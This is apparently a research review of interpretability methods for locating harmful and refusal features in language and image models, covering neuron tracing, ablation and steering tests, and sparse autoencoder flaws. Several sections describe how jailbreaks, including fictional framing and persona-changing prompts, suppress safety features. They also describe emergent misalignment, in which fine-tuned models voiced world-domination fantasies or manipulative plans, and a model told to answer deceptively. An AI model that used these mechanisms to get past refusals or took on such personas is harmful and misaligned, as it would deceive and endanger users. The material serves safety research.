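An influential 2024 account described refusal in terms of a single direction in the residual stream. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a separate direction for harmfulness. Steering along this direction could lead models to classify harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's classification of the request. A model may even refuse an instruction that it internally classifies as harmless.

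The feature influence score (FIS) also doesn't separate features that carry harm from features that recognise it. If the source neurons represent the topic, setting them to zero can change later neurons for recognition, refusal and harmful content alike. FIS leaves out the direction of each change, too.

### Amplifying and suppressing the traced neurons

Strengthening and weakening the traced neurons tests their role more directly. In the first paper, Shi and colleagues did this on three image generators with nudity prompts, using the same strength for amplification and suppression. At the default λ = 2, suppression multiplies a neuron's value by −1, so amplification presumably multiplies it by 3. In TraceRouter++, they repeated the test on Stable Diffusion and added two language models. All values are DSR in per cent.

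| Model | Version | Unchanged | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | TraceRouter | 82.2 | 72.2 | 99.2 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | TraceRouter | 75.6 | 66.6 | 92.7 |
| Show-o2 | TraceRouter | 85.6 | 79.4 | 93.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | TraceRouter++ | 82.2 | 73.5 | 98.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | TraceRouter++ | 63.2 | 75.8 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TraceRouter++ | 49.0 | 78.6 | 18.2 |

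In image generators, amplifying the features makes the model less safe and suppressing them makes it safer, as predicted for features that carry harm. In the first paper, the traced paths are called a "sensitive semantic switch" and described as the exact neural roots of unsafe generation.

The increase in DSR from suppressing the traced paths is better evidence for this than the decrease from amplifying them. Suppressing random paths in Stable Diffusion lowered the DSR even more than amplifying the traced ones did, so disrupting this model can make it less safe whether or not the neurons are related to nudity.

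On language models, the effects are reversed. Amplifying the traced neurons raises the DSR by 12.6 points on LLaMA3 and 29.6 on LLaVA, as one would expect if these neurons help the model recognise or refuse harmful requests. Suppressing them lowers the DSR by 30.8 points on LLaVA but only 1.8 on LLaMA3 (standard deviation 1.4 over five runs), so the evidence for LLaMA3 comes almost entirely from amplification.

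LLaVA's score fell too far for the drop to come only from the most dangerous requests. Before suppression, it scored 49.0%, which matches its average on requests hidden in pictures. In that set, the three easiest of the ten categories average 97% without a defence. If the suppression test used the same set, the average for those three must have fallen to 61% or less, even if the DSR in the other seven dropped to zero. Suppression seems to have made LLaVA broadly less cautious.

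Broken text could explain part of the rise in DSR under amplification, since it would probably count as a successful defence. Shi and colleagues do not report accuracy or needless refusals for the amplified models. This objection doesn't apply to the fall under suppression, because broken text would have raised the DSR.

In the caption to these results, Shi and colleagues attribute the gains on language models to "refusal amplification". In an appendix, they give a slightly different interpretation, that the routes process harmfulness and contribute to later refusals but don't encode refusal itself. They base this on the earlier finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The DSR can't test this interpretation, because it would change in the same way whether the routes encoded recognition of harm or refusal.

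*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggests a way to test what the traced neurons do. Researchers could increase the neurons' activations on harmless prompts, then check whether the model now classifies the prompts as harmful or merely refuses them. Multiplying the activations might not be enough, because a recognition neuron that is near zero on harmless prompts would stay near zero. Adding a fixed amount would avoid this problem.

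### Suppression results that disagree

These findings are hard to square with the rest of the two papers, because TraceRouter itself is supposed to work by suppressing the traced neurons. The next table collects the DSR for every edit to the traced neurons that TraceRouter++ reports at its main settings:

| Edit | LLaMA3 | LLaVA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 49.0 | 82.2 |
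| Amplification | 75.8 | 78.6 | 73.5 |
| Suppression | 61.4 | 18.2 | 98.8 |
| "Hard intervention" | 74.2 | 77.4 | 96.3 |
| Linear steering | 97.4 | 95.7 | 72.2 |
| TraceRouter | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| TraceRouter++ | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 |

On Stable Diffusion, "suppression" and TraceRouter have the same average, as they should if they are the same operation. On LLaMA3 they differ by 37.8 points, and on LLaVA by 80.4. Neither paper mentions the difference.

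A difference in strength alone doesn't easily explain it. If "hard intervention" sets the neurons to zero, as its name suggests, then LLaVA's DSR would be 78.6% with the neurons amplified, 49.0% with them unchanged and 77.4% with them at zero. Amplifying and removing the same neurons would have almost the same effect. This is possible, since both edits disrupt the model, but it would make the amplification result poor evidence that the neurons support refusal.

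The hard intervention may have amplified the neurons in the language models and weakened them in the image generator. That would explain why its scores are all within 2.5 points of the better result from the amplification and suppression test: 74.2 and 75.8 on LLaMA3, 77.4 and 78.6 on LLaVA, and 96.3 and 98.8 on Stable Diffusion.

The same may be true of TraceRouter. A negative λ would amplify the traced neurons, and the first paper doesn't give λ for language models, saying only that it was tuned to balance safety and utility. If λ was negative there, TraceRouter would have made those models safer by strengthening their response to harmful requests, and it would be wrong to say that it severed a harmful circuit. However, Shi and colleagues describe the language-model results as severing circuits too, and amplification would have to be much more effective than the version they tested to reach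 99%.

It is also unclear why TraceRouter++ raises the DSR. The method maps activations towards harmless values, which should lower a recognition neuron's activation on harmful prompts. Judging by the suppression results, this should make a language model less safe.

The map could help if many of the traced neurons have lower activations on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, because it would then raise them. This is possible, since FIS doesn't compare the two kinds of prompt. Alternatively, the edited model might fail to detect the harmful part of a request and answer a harmless version instead, which would count as a successful defence. But the example answers in TraceRouter++ are explicit refusals, so in those cases the model evidently still recognised the danger.

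Knowing the value of λ for each language model, and the average direction in which the map moves the traced neurons, would resolve much of the uncertainty about whether these neurons carry harm or recognise it. Without those values, the tests support a role in harmful content on Stable Diffusion but leave the role on language models open, though recognition or refusal is likelier there.

### Safety features that other features hold down

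So far, the problem has been features that are active on harmful prompts, but a model can also become unsafe because a feature that supports refusal is inactive. Assogba and colleagues found that the features they selected became weaker inside jailbreaks, and Swain and Dutta (2026) investigate why in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*.

A feature may be silent because nothing in the prompt drives it, or because other active features inhibit it. For example, framing a dangerous request as fiction might activate story features that inhibit a feature for recognising danger. Swain and Dutta call such a feature suppressed, though here the suppression comes from the model and not from a researcher's edit. They measure it with a score called counterfactual activation potential (CAP):

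CAP = z(α) · z(γ) · SC

Here α is how strongly the residual stream points along the direction the feature responds to, and γ is the total inhibition the feature receives. Both are averages over refused prompts. The z converts each value to its distance from the mean across features, in standard deviations. SC, or safety criticality, is the share of refused prompts on which the model complies once the feature is set to zero.

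Suppose two active features have strengths of 4 and 2 and inhibit a safety feature with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Then γ = 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6. If a fictional framing raises the first strength from 4 to 12, γ rises to 6.6.

CAP can be high even when two of its three factors are low, although Swain and Dutta write that it is high only when all three are high. A feature with z-values of 2 and 1 and an SC of 0.5 has a CAP of 1. A feature with z-values of −2 and −1 and the same SC also has a CAP of 1, despite having weak input and little inhibition.

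Swain and Dutta's definition of suppression also misses features that are completely suppressed, because it requires α to be positive. The inhibiting features write to the residual stream, so α already includes their effect. If the safety feature's other inputs contribute 6 and inhibition removes 2.6, α is 3.4 and the feature can count as suppressed. If inhibition removes 6.6, α is −0.6, so the feature is silent but does not count as suppressed.

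They studied five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 86,157 prompts each, using transcoder features. To find candidates, they scored each feature by multiplying its mean strength by the number of prompts on which it fired, then subtracted its score on harmless prompts from its score on refused ones. This is almost the same calculation as ΔWFS. They then re-ranked the features by how consistently each one differed between the two groups of prompts.

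In each model, between 78% and 100% of the 50 candidate features changed at least one refusal into compliance when set to zero. One changed refusal is a lenient criterion, but the most critical feature in each model had an SC between 54% and 83%. This is good evidence that contrasting harmful and harmless prompts can select features that refusal depends on. The comparison favours such features, though, because the model had refused every harmful prompt in it.

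Swain and Dutta compared refused prompts with jailbreaks that framed the same request differently. They report ten features for each of three instruction-trained models. Activation fell in 20 of the 30 features, and inhibition rose in 19 of those 20. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B, where one feature's inhibition quadrupled and its activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9. In two other features, activation rose despite stronger inhibition.

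Swain and Dutta also increased the inhibition directly, without changing the prompt. At the highest setting, 29% of refusals turned into compliance, compared with 5% when they strengthened random features in the same layers. Restoring a single safety feature on a jailbroken prompt rarely brought the refusal back. They conclude that refusal depends on several features together, which agrees with what Siu and colleagues found for larger blocks.

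Jailbreaks do not always suppress safety features, even essential ones. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, the feature with the highest SC, 82.5%, became 16% more active under the jailbreaks. A feature's direction does not reliably show its role either. In Gemma-2-2B, the candidates pointed slightly towards refusal, but in Qwen3-8B, those with the highest CAP pointed away from it.

The search tests a feature only on refused prompts where the feature is active, so it can't find a safety feature that other features always suppress.

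### Persona features

In 2025, researchers reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model trained only to write insecure code sometimes produced fantasies of world domination when asked about unrelated topics. The effect occurs without a harmful request, so the features behind it must do something other than respond to a dangerous topic.

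OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that carry harm in GPT-4o. Feature 10, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. In the base model's training texts, it fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it responded most to those meant to change which character the model is playing.

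This feature is closest to the harmful-content role, but it represents a kind of speaker more than any particular content. Steering shows that it makes the model less safe, though someone who saw only its response to jailbreak prompts might mistake it for a jailbreak detector that protects the model.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicated the result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained each model on bad medical advice and measured how this changed its average activations just before it began to answer. They then kept the 200 features, out of 131,072, whose directions best matched that change.

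To estimate each feature's effect, the researchers used it to steer the model on 32 questions, such as what to do with a lost wallet containing $500. Each question had one acceptable and one misaligned answer. They then picked ten features in one layer of each model, based on these results, automatic labels and their own judgement.

For several of the ten features, a label based on the text that activates them can hide their role. When the researchers strengthened one Llama feature and asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world, it described manipulating and isolating people. Judged only by its inputs, this looks like a topic feature, because it fires on texts about abusive relationships, including educational ones. Another feature fires on the opening quotation mark just before a discriminatory remark, which suggests a role in producing the remark. The label of one Qwen feature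 even mentions requests that trigger refusals.

Setting the ten features to zero considerably reduced the rate of misaligned answers in both models and left the answers coherent, but some misalignment remained. The test used 64 answers to each of eight questions. The researchers don't report removing ten other features for comparison, so it is uncertain how much of the reduction is specific to these ten.

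The selected features were fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 features appeared every time in Llama and 158 in Qwen. These included all ten of the chosen Llama features but only five of the ten chosen Qwen features.

Many of these features also became stronger after training on good medical advice, though usually by less. In the post, the researchers hypothesise with "extremely low confidence" that the original chat model strongly suppresses these features and that any further training partly reverses this suppression.

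## Why a feature linked to harm may not cause it

A claim that a feature is responsible for harmful output can mean four things. The feature may be more active when the output is harmful, which is an association. Changing the feature may change the output, which is an effect. The feature may be necessary, so that the harmful output disappears without it. Or it may be sufficient, so that switching it on produces harmful output from a harmless prompt.

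An invented model shows how a feature can be linked to harm without causing it. Features a and b both have strength 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one, and y is the amount of harmful output. Each row of the table has a different rule for y, and the last three columns show how much y changes.

| Rule | a set to 0 on a harmful prompt | a set to 1 on a harmless prompt | a set to 5 on a harmless prompt |
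|---|---|---|---|
| y = b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y = the smaller of a and b | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| y = the larger of a and b | 0 | +1 | +5 |
| y = a | −1 | +1 | +5 |
| y = b, plus any excess of a over 3 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

In every row, feature a is perfectly associated with harm and has a ΔWFS of 1. Under the first rule, it has no effect on harm. It is necessary but not sufficient for harm under the second, sufficient but not necessary under the third, and both under the fourth. Under the last rule, it has no effect at its normal strengths, but steering it strongly still produces harmful output.

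Recording activations on new prompts is enough to show that a feature is associated with harm, but showing that it has an effect requires an intervention. Testing whether the feature is necessary or sufficient also requires intervening at strengths that the feature takes on real prompts, because strong steering alone can't distinguish the last two rules.

### Tests at natural strengths

Che and Li (2026) propose tests of this kind in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. They use matched pairs of prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Installation copies the feature's strength from the first prompt into the second, and removal does the reverse. They divide the resulting change in behaviour by the natural difference between the prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60% of one set of prompts and 10% of the matched set. If installation raises the 10% to 30%, it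 reproduces 20 of the 50 percentage points, a score of 0.4. In a third test, called rescue, they damage the model at an earlier layer, restore the feature at a later one, and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

They applied these tests to features in Gemma 2 2B-IT that an earlier study had linked to whether the model recognises a film, city, song or basketball player. Steering the "unknown entity" feature as that study did raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But setting the feature near the top of its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Installation scored 0.12 and removal 0.07, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The feature therefore behaves much like a does under the last rule in the table. The sample was small, though. The natural difference was 41 answers over 148 pairs,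 so a score of 0.12 is a net change of five answers, and the feature may still have a modest natural role.

The tests can also give a clear positive result. A set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M scored about 0.95 on both installation and removal. An example closer to the subject of harm is a refusal direction. Setting it to the value it usually has on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points. Removing it at the same layer and token lowered refusals by only 6 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Testing removal at a single layer and token can therefore badly underestimate how much a model depends on a feature or direction.

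Tests of necessity and sufficiency also gave different results in practice. Che and Li fitted a direction for known versus unknown entities in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, installing the direction, which tests sufficiency, scored 0.89, while removing it, which tests necessity, scored 0.07. In Gemma, the scores were 0.27 and 0.61.

### What activations cannot show

Most searches for harmful features never get as far as these tests. They rank features by how their activations vary with the behaviour, and then researchers steer or ablate the winners. Guo, Li and Chen examined this step in October 2026 in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. The quantity they want to know is the intervention attribution:

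α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

H is the model's activation at the chosen layer, over all tokens after the first. F(H) is an output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and ∇F(H) is its gradient. Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes, and E averages over prompts. Δ is the same on every prompt for steering, but for ablation it depends on how strongly the feature fires. Attribution patching computes α with one backward pass per prompt.

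Their first result is that activations and outputs, however carefully someone analyses them, generally don't determine α. Take a layer with two neurons and two observed prompts, with activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. Three different models fit these observations perfectly:

| Possible model | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 0) | Effect of steering along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
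| F = x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| F = x₁ + 5x₂ | 0 | 1 | 4.6 |
| F = x₁ − 5x₂ | 0 | 1 | −3.4 |

Any correlation, significance test or difference of averages gives the same result for all three, but the effect of steering differs in both size and sign. The general proof also works this way, by adding a term to F that is zero at every observed activation but has a slope in some direction along which those activations never vary. If the average edit has any component outside the directions in which the activations do vary, α could be any number.

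This condition held almost automatically in the experiments because Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 per group. The differences between the prompts in a group span at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands per token, and typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside that span. With enough varied prompts, the edit could fall inside the span, and this argument would no longer apply. Even when it does apply, anyone who has the model can find α by computing the gradient.

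### Three sources of error

The second result explains what goes wrong when someone predicts an intervention from an association. A linear probe regresses the output on the feature's activation, and its slope implies a change ρ for any given edit. Guo and colleagues prove that

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises when the output is curved, which makes the slope between prompts differ from the average of the slopes at individual prompts. The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's feature is correlated with something else that the edit doesn't change. The covariance arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more (or less) sensitive to it.

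The omitted-variable term matters most for harmful content. Let H = (X, X), so that two coordinates always have the same value, and let F = x₂, so that only the second affects the output. A probe on the first coordinate gives ρ = 1, because the output rises by 1 whenever that coordinate rises by 1. An edit that adds 1 to the first coordinate alone is (1, 0), and the gradient is (0, 1). Their product is 0, so α = 0, which matches the true effect. If the first coordinate represented the topic of weapons and the second drove the writing of instructions, the topic would appear to cause the harmful output in every harmful example, even though changing it alone would have no effect.

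Guo and colleagues give one such example for each term. The actual effects in this table follow directly from their formulas:

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction ρ | Attribution α | Actual effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variable |
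| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Edit–gradient covariance |

In the last row, the probe matches the effect of the ablation exactly, but the attribution is twice as large as it should be because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

### How large is the gap?

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one sparse autoencoder for each. Their eleven tasks covered factual recall (such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak"), word puzzles, patterns within the prompt and arithmetic. None involved harmful content, and F was the log-probability of one short, known answer. A harmful reply can run to several paragraphs, so anyone applying the method to harmful content would first have to choose what to measure.

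For features selected by a standard importance test, the median ratio of the attribution to the probe's coefficient was between 2.8% and 4.6%, depending on the model. The probe therefore typically overstated the effect by a factor of 20 to 35. When the researchers steered by a small amount, the attribution matched the result almost perfectly. But at five times a feature's maximum activation, which is in the range many striking steering demonstrations use, the attribution was wrong by more than half for most features.

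They also ablated features one at a time. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe almost entirely missed the attribution of about a third of the features, mostly because they never fire at the last token, the only one the probe read. Training probes on every position fixed most of these misses, but the probes still overestimated the effects overall.

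The choice of score also changed which features the researchers picked. In every combination of model and task, ablating sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect on new prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. In most combinations, it also had a larger effect than ablating sets chosen by differences between class averages, the comparison closest to TraceRouter.

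### A safety-related example

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split in a setting more relevant to safety. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and used an existing probe that detects truth from the model's activations. They ranked the autoencoder's features once by alignment with the probe and once by the gradient of the model's answer. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

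Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones. Features chosen partly by gradient would be expected to affect the answers more, but the test confirms that a deception detector can rely heavily on features that hardly affect the answer.

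Even the effective features didn't control honesty. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct, and the model's accuracy did not improve.

### Where this leaves TraceRouter's scores

ΔWFS is a difference between class averages, so the non-identification result applies to it. It also can't measure an effect on harmful output because Shi and colleagues compute it only from activations at the onset layer and the labels of the prompts. Replacing every later layer of the model could change the output completely, but ΔWFS would stay the same.

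The feature influence score (FIS) comes from an intervention, but it measures the effect on later neurons, not on the output. A neuron can respond strongly to the sources and still have no effect on the output, like the first coordinate in H = (X, X).

The TraceRouter defence results supply some of the missing evidence that the traced neurons, as a group, cause harmful output. TraceRouter++ replaces the neurons' values with harmless ones, which resembles Che and Li's removal test. This prevented nearly all the nudity that Stable Diffusion 1.4 otherwise produced on ordinary prompts, but it can't show which of the neurons matter. Neither TraceRouter paper reports the corresponding installation test, which would give the traced neurons their harmful values while the model processes a harmless prompt.

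### Readable features are not always useful ones

Researchers often choose features to steer because people can understand them. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this practice on 90 sparse autoencoders, which covered three language models, five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability much as Cunningham and colleagues did, using a language model's descriptions and predictions. They scored steering by having a judge rate whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

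The autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of autoencoders, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders (0.54) and slightly negative among some of the densest, though the negative values could be due to chance.

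Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among the features selected this way, interpretability no longer correlated with steering scores. These results compare whole autoencoders, so they don't directly show that a clearly labelled feature steers badly. Still, a clear label such as "instructions for weapons" is weak evidence that changing the feature will change what the model writes.

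### Are single features necessary?

Harmful concepts are hard to test because nobody has a complete list of the inputs that should activate them. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing features that respond to only one word and its variants. They ablated such features in 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. In 178 of those layers, ablating a feature lowered the model's score for that feature's word significantly more than ablating comparable features did.

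"Necessary" is a strong word for this result. On Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope autoencoders, the average fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. Even the larger fall reduces the odds of the word by only about 23%. The features contribute measurably to the prediction, but the model can often make it without them.

Ablations in early layers had little direct effect on the word's score but disrupted later layers about seven times as much as ablations in late layers did. If harmful features behave the same way, a researcher who ablated one near the onset layer and measured only the output would underestimate its effect inside the model.

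Recovery also varied with the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues read the word's rank directly from the ablated layer and counted the word as recovered if its rank stayed within roughly twice the original. This happened for 96–98% of features with LlamaScope autoencoders and 62–71% with GemmaScope on the Gemma-2 models. Because they measured the rank before any later layer had run, the recovery reflects information already present elsewhere in the same layer.

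They attribute the difference mainly to how the autoencoders were trained. But the LlamaScope results come from Llama-based models and the GemmaScope results from Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models. On one model, Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope features recovered 91% of the time and those of another autoencoder family only 68%, which shows that the autoencoder can affect the result even when the model is the same.

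### Backups and self-repair

If ablating a feature has no effect, the feature may be irrelevant, or something else may compensate for its removal. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two reasons why ablating one feature often fails to reveal its role. An autoencoder may split a concept between several features, and the model may recover the same information from another token.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B against three features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder, to suppress them. Suppressing any one left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three together produced answers that were grammatical but had placeholder words instead of content. Steering in random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount rarely had this effect. A strict detector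 found placeholder text in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions, compared with 7 of 72 with the three features suppressed. A reader could not have predicted from the labels that a tomato soup recipe depended on these features.

Sometimes the substitute becomes important only after the ablation, an effect researchers call self-repair. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three attention heads that mainly write the name. The model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

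Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in any test of single components in the intact model. So they measure each component's ablation effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank components by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model.

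FIS would probably miss this kind of backup, because it assigns zero to any neuron that becomes positive only when the sources are removed. An attack that restores the harmful output could then depend on a neuron that the trace left out.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that many of these components already push against the main one in the normal model, and that ablation only releases this pressure. They describe a later component's contribution as

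E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 when the main component has its normal value, 0 at the midpoint between two opposite prompts, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite prompt. With own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, the contribution is −0.3 normally, 0.2 at the midpoint and 0.7 after a full swap. Someone who looked only before and after would think that a helper had woken up, but the same coefficient applied throughout.

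On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. The fitted lines also predicted intermediate values well. Seven of ten heads in the GPT-2 circuit followed the same rule, all opposing the main signal. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that scores from the intact model identified the backups better than chance, which means the real backups can't be completely inactive in that model. Rushing and Nanda had earlier found, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), that a few neurons often account for most of a layer's repair while many others change slightly in both directions, so one simple rule may not cover all of them.

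The dose scale also shows how extreme zero ablation can be. The source neuron in the earlier example averages 5.0 on harmful prompts (λ = 1) and 4.5 on harmless ones (λ = −1), so setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −19. Ahmad and colleagues found a straight line only between −1 and 1, so an ablation this far outside that range may reveal little about how the model normally responds.

A feature with a large ablation effect may be only one of many causes of harmful output. If the output requires both a topic feature and an instruction feature, as under the second rule in the first table, removing either one eliminates all of it. Each feature then appears to account for 100% of the harm, and the shares add up to 200%. A large effect may also come from general damage to the model. To find out whether a suspected feature acts alone, researchers would have to ablate it, look for features whose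 effects have grown, and then test the whole group together.

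## What sparse autoencoders miss or distort

A sparse autoencoder's features are learned in training, and they can be incomplete or misleading. If ablating a "weapons" feature has little effect, the model may not rely on its concept of weapons, or the autoencoder may have captured only part of that concept.

### Splitting and absorption

A broad feature often splits into narrower ones in a larger autoencoder, as the San Francisco feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppose a small autoencoder has one violence feature that fires with strength 2 on every harmful prompt and never on harmless ones, so its ΔWFS is 2. A larger autoencoder might have separate features for shootings, stabbings, beatings and explosions, each firing at the same strength on a quarter of those harmful prompts. Each would have a ΔWFS of 0.5. A feature for an irrelevant difference in style, with a ΔWFS of 1, would rank below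 the single violence feature but above all four narrower ones.

Absorption is harder to notice. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe it as a failure of a general feature, such as "math", to fire when a more specific one, such as "algebra", fires instead. Sparsity encourages this. Suppose a model represents any harmful request as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the subject is nerve agents, so a request for a nerve agent is (1, 1). If nearly every text about nerve agents in the training data is a harmful request, the autoencoder can describe it in two ways:

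| Features used for (1, 1) | Active features | Sum of strengths | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful request" (1, 0) and "nerve agents" (0, 1) | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| "Nerve agents" alone, with direction (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A sparse autoencoder can describe a request for nerve agents with two features, "harmful request" and "nerve agents", or with a single "nerve agents" feature that also encodes harmfulness. Training favours the single feature, because it lowers the sparsity penalty or, in a Top-K autoencoder, lets another feature activate. The "harmful request" feature then does not activate on requests for nerve agents, although the model still represents them as harmful. The examples that activate it most strongly would all be harmful requests, so inspecting them would not reveal the gap.

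TraceRouter partly avoids this fault because it converts features back into neurons and changes those neurons on every input. If it selected the "harmful request" feature, it would identify neuron 1 as the source, and neuron 1 also carries the harmful part of the nerve-agent request. A defence that subtracted the "harmful request" feature only when that feature fired would miss the nerve-agent request.

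### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Sparsity doesn't always single out one set of features. In an invented layer, weapons have the direction (0.8, 0.6) and instructions have (0.6, 0.8). Dictionary A contains those two directions, and dictionary B contains (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Input | Activation | Strengths in A | Strengths in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons only | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
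| Instructions only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Both | (1.4, 1.4) | 1 and 1 | 1.4 and 1.4 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three inputs perfectly, but neither feature in B stands for a single concept. Training a Top-K autoencoder on reconstruction error alone, with two features kept per input, does not favour A, so the random starting values could determine which dictionary it learns. Keeping only one feature per input would favour A, because B could no longer reconstruct the first two inputs exactly.

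TraceRouter's autoencoder also trains on reconstruction error alone. Neither paper gives the number of features its autoencoder keeps per input. Shi and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the autoencoder for each of the five runs of TraceRouter++, or whether those runs selected the same neurons.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded in a 2025 Google DeepMind research update that current autoencoders are far from finding a canonical set of a model's true concepts. They were also unsure whether such a set exists.

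### Features that fail to fire

People usually judge a feature by the texts that activate it, but those texts don't show where the feature should have activated and didn't. Tian and colleagues measured these misses by giving GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature and asking for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it.

One test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages written by GPT-4.1-mini, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. People rated 79% of 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate the feature, so poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't explain the failures.

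Only about 6% of the readable features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude almost four-fifths of the sampled features, which either fired too rarely or didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Low sensitivity could be more common among the excluded features.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Larger autoencoders also had lower sensitivity in all seven designs the researchers compared, including one meant to reduce the problems of scaling.

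A feature can score highly even if its label is misleading. Suppose a feature is labeled "harmful requests", but all its examples are about bombs. GPT-4.1-mini would write more passages about bombs, and the feature could score 100% even if it never activates on requests about poison.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a specific cause of missed activations in Top-K autoencoders. A feature has to be among the K highest-scoring ones to fire, so a small change in wording can switch it off. In this invented example, K is 2:

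| Feature | Score on the original request | Score on a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Poison | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Person | 1.08 | 1.09 |

The poison feature's score falls by less than 3%, but its strength drops from 1.10 to zero because the person feature overtakes it. In one of Huang and colleagues' real cases, with K = 128, a feature ranked 128th, only 0.022 above the cut-off. It fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

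Researchers trained autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. The table shows the averages for rare features, defined as those active in 0.5% to 5% of cases.

| What varied | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept per input (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Features in the dictionary (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

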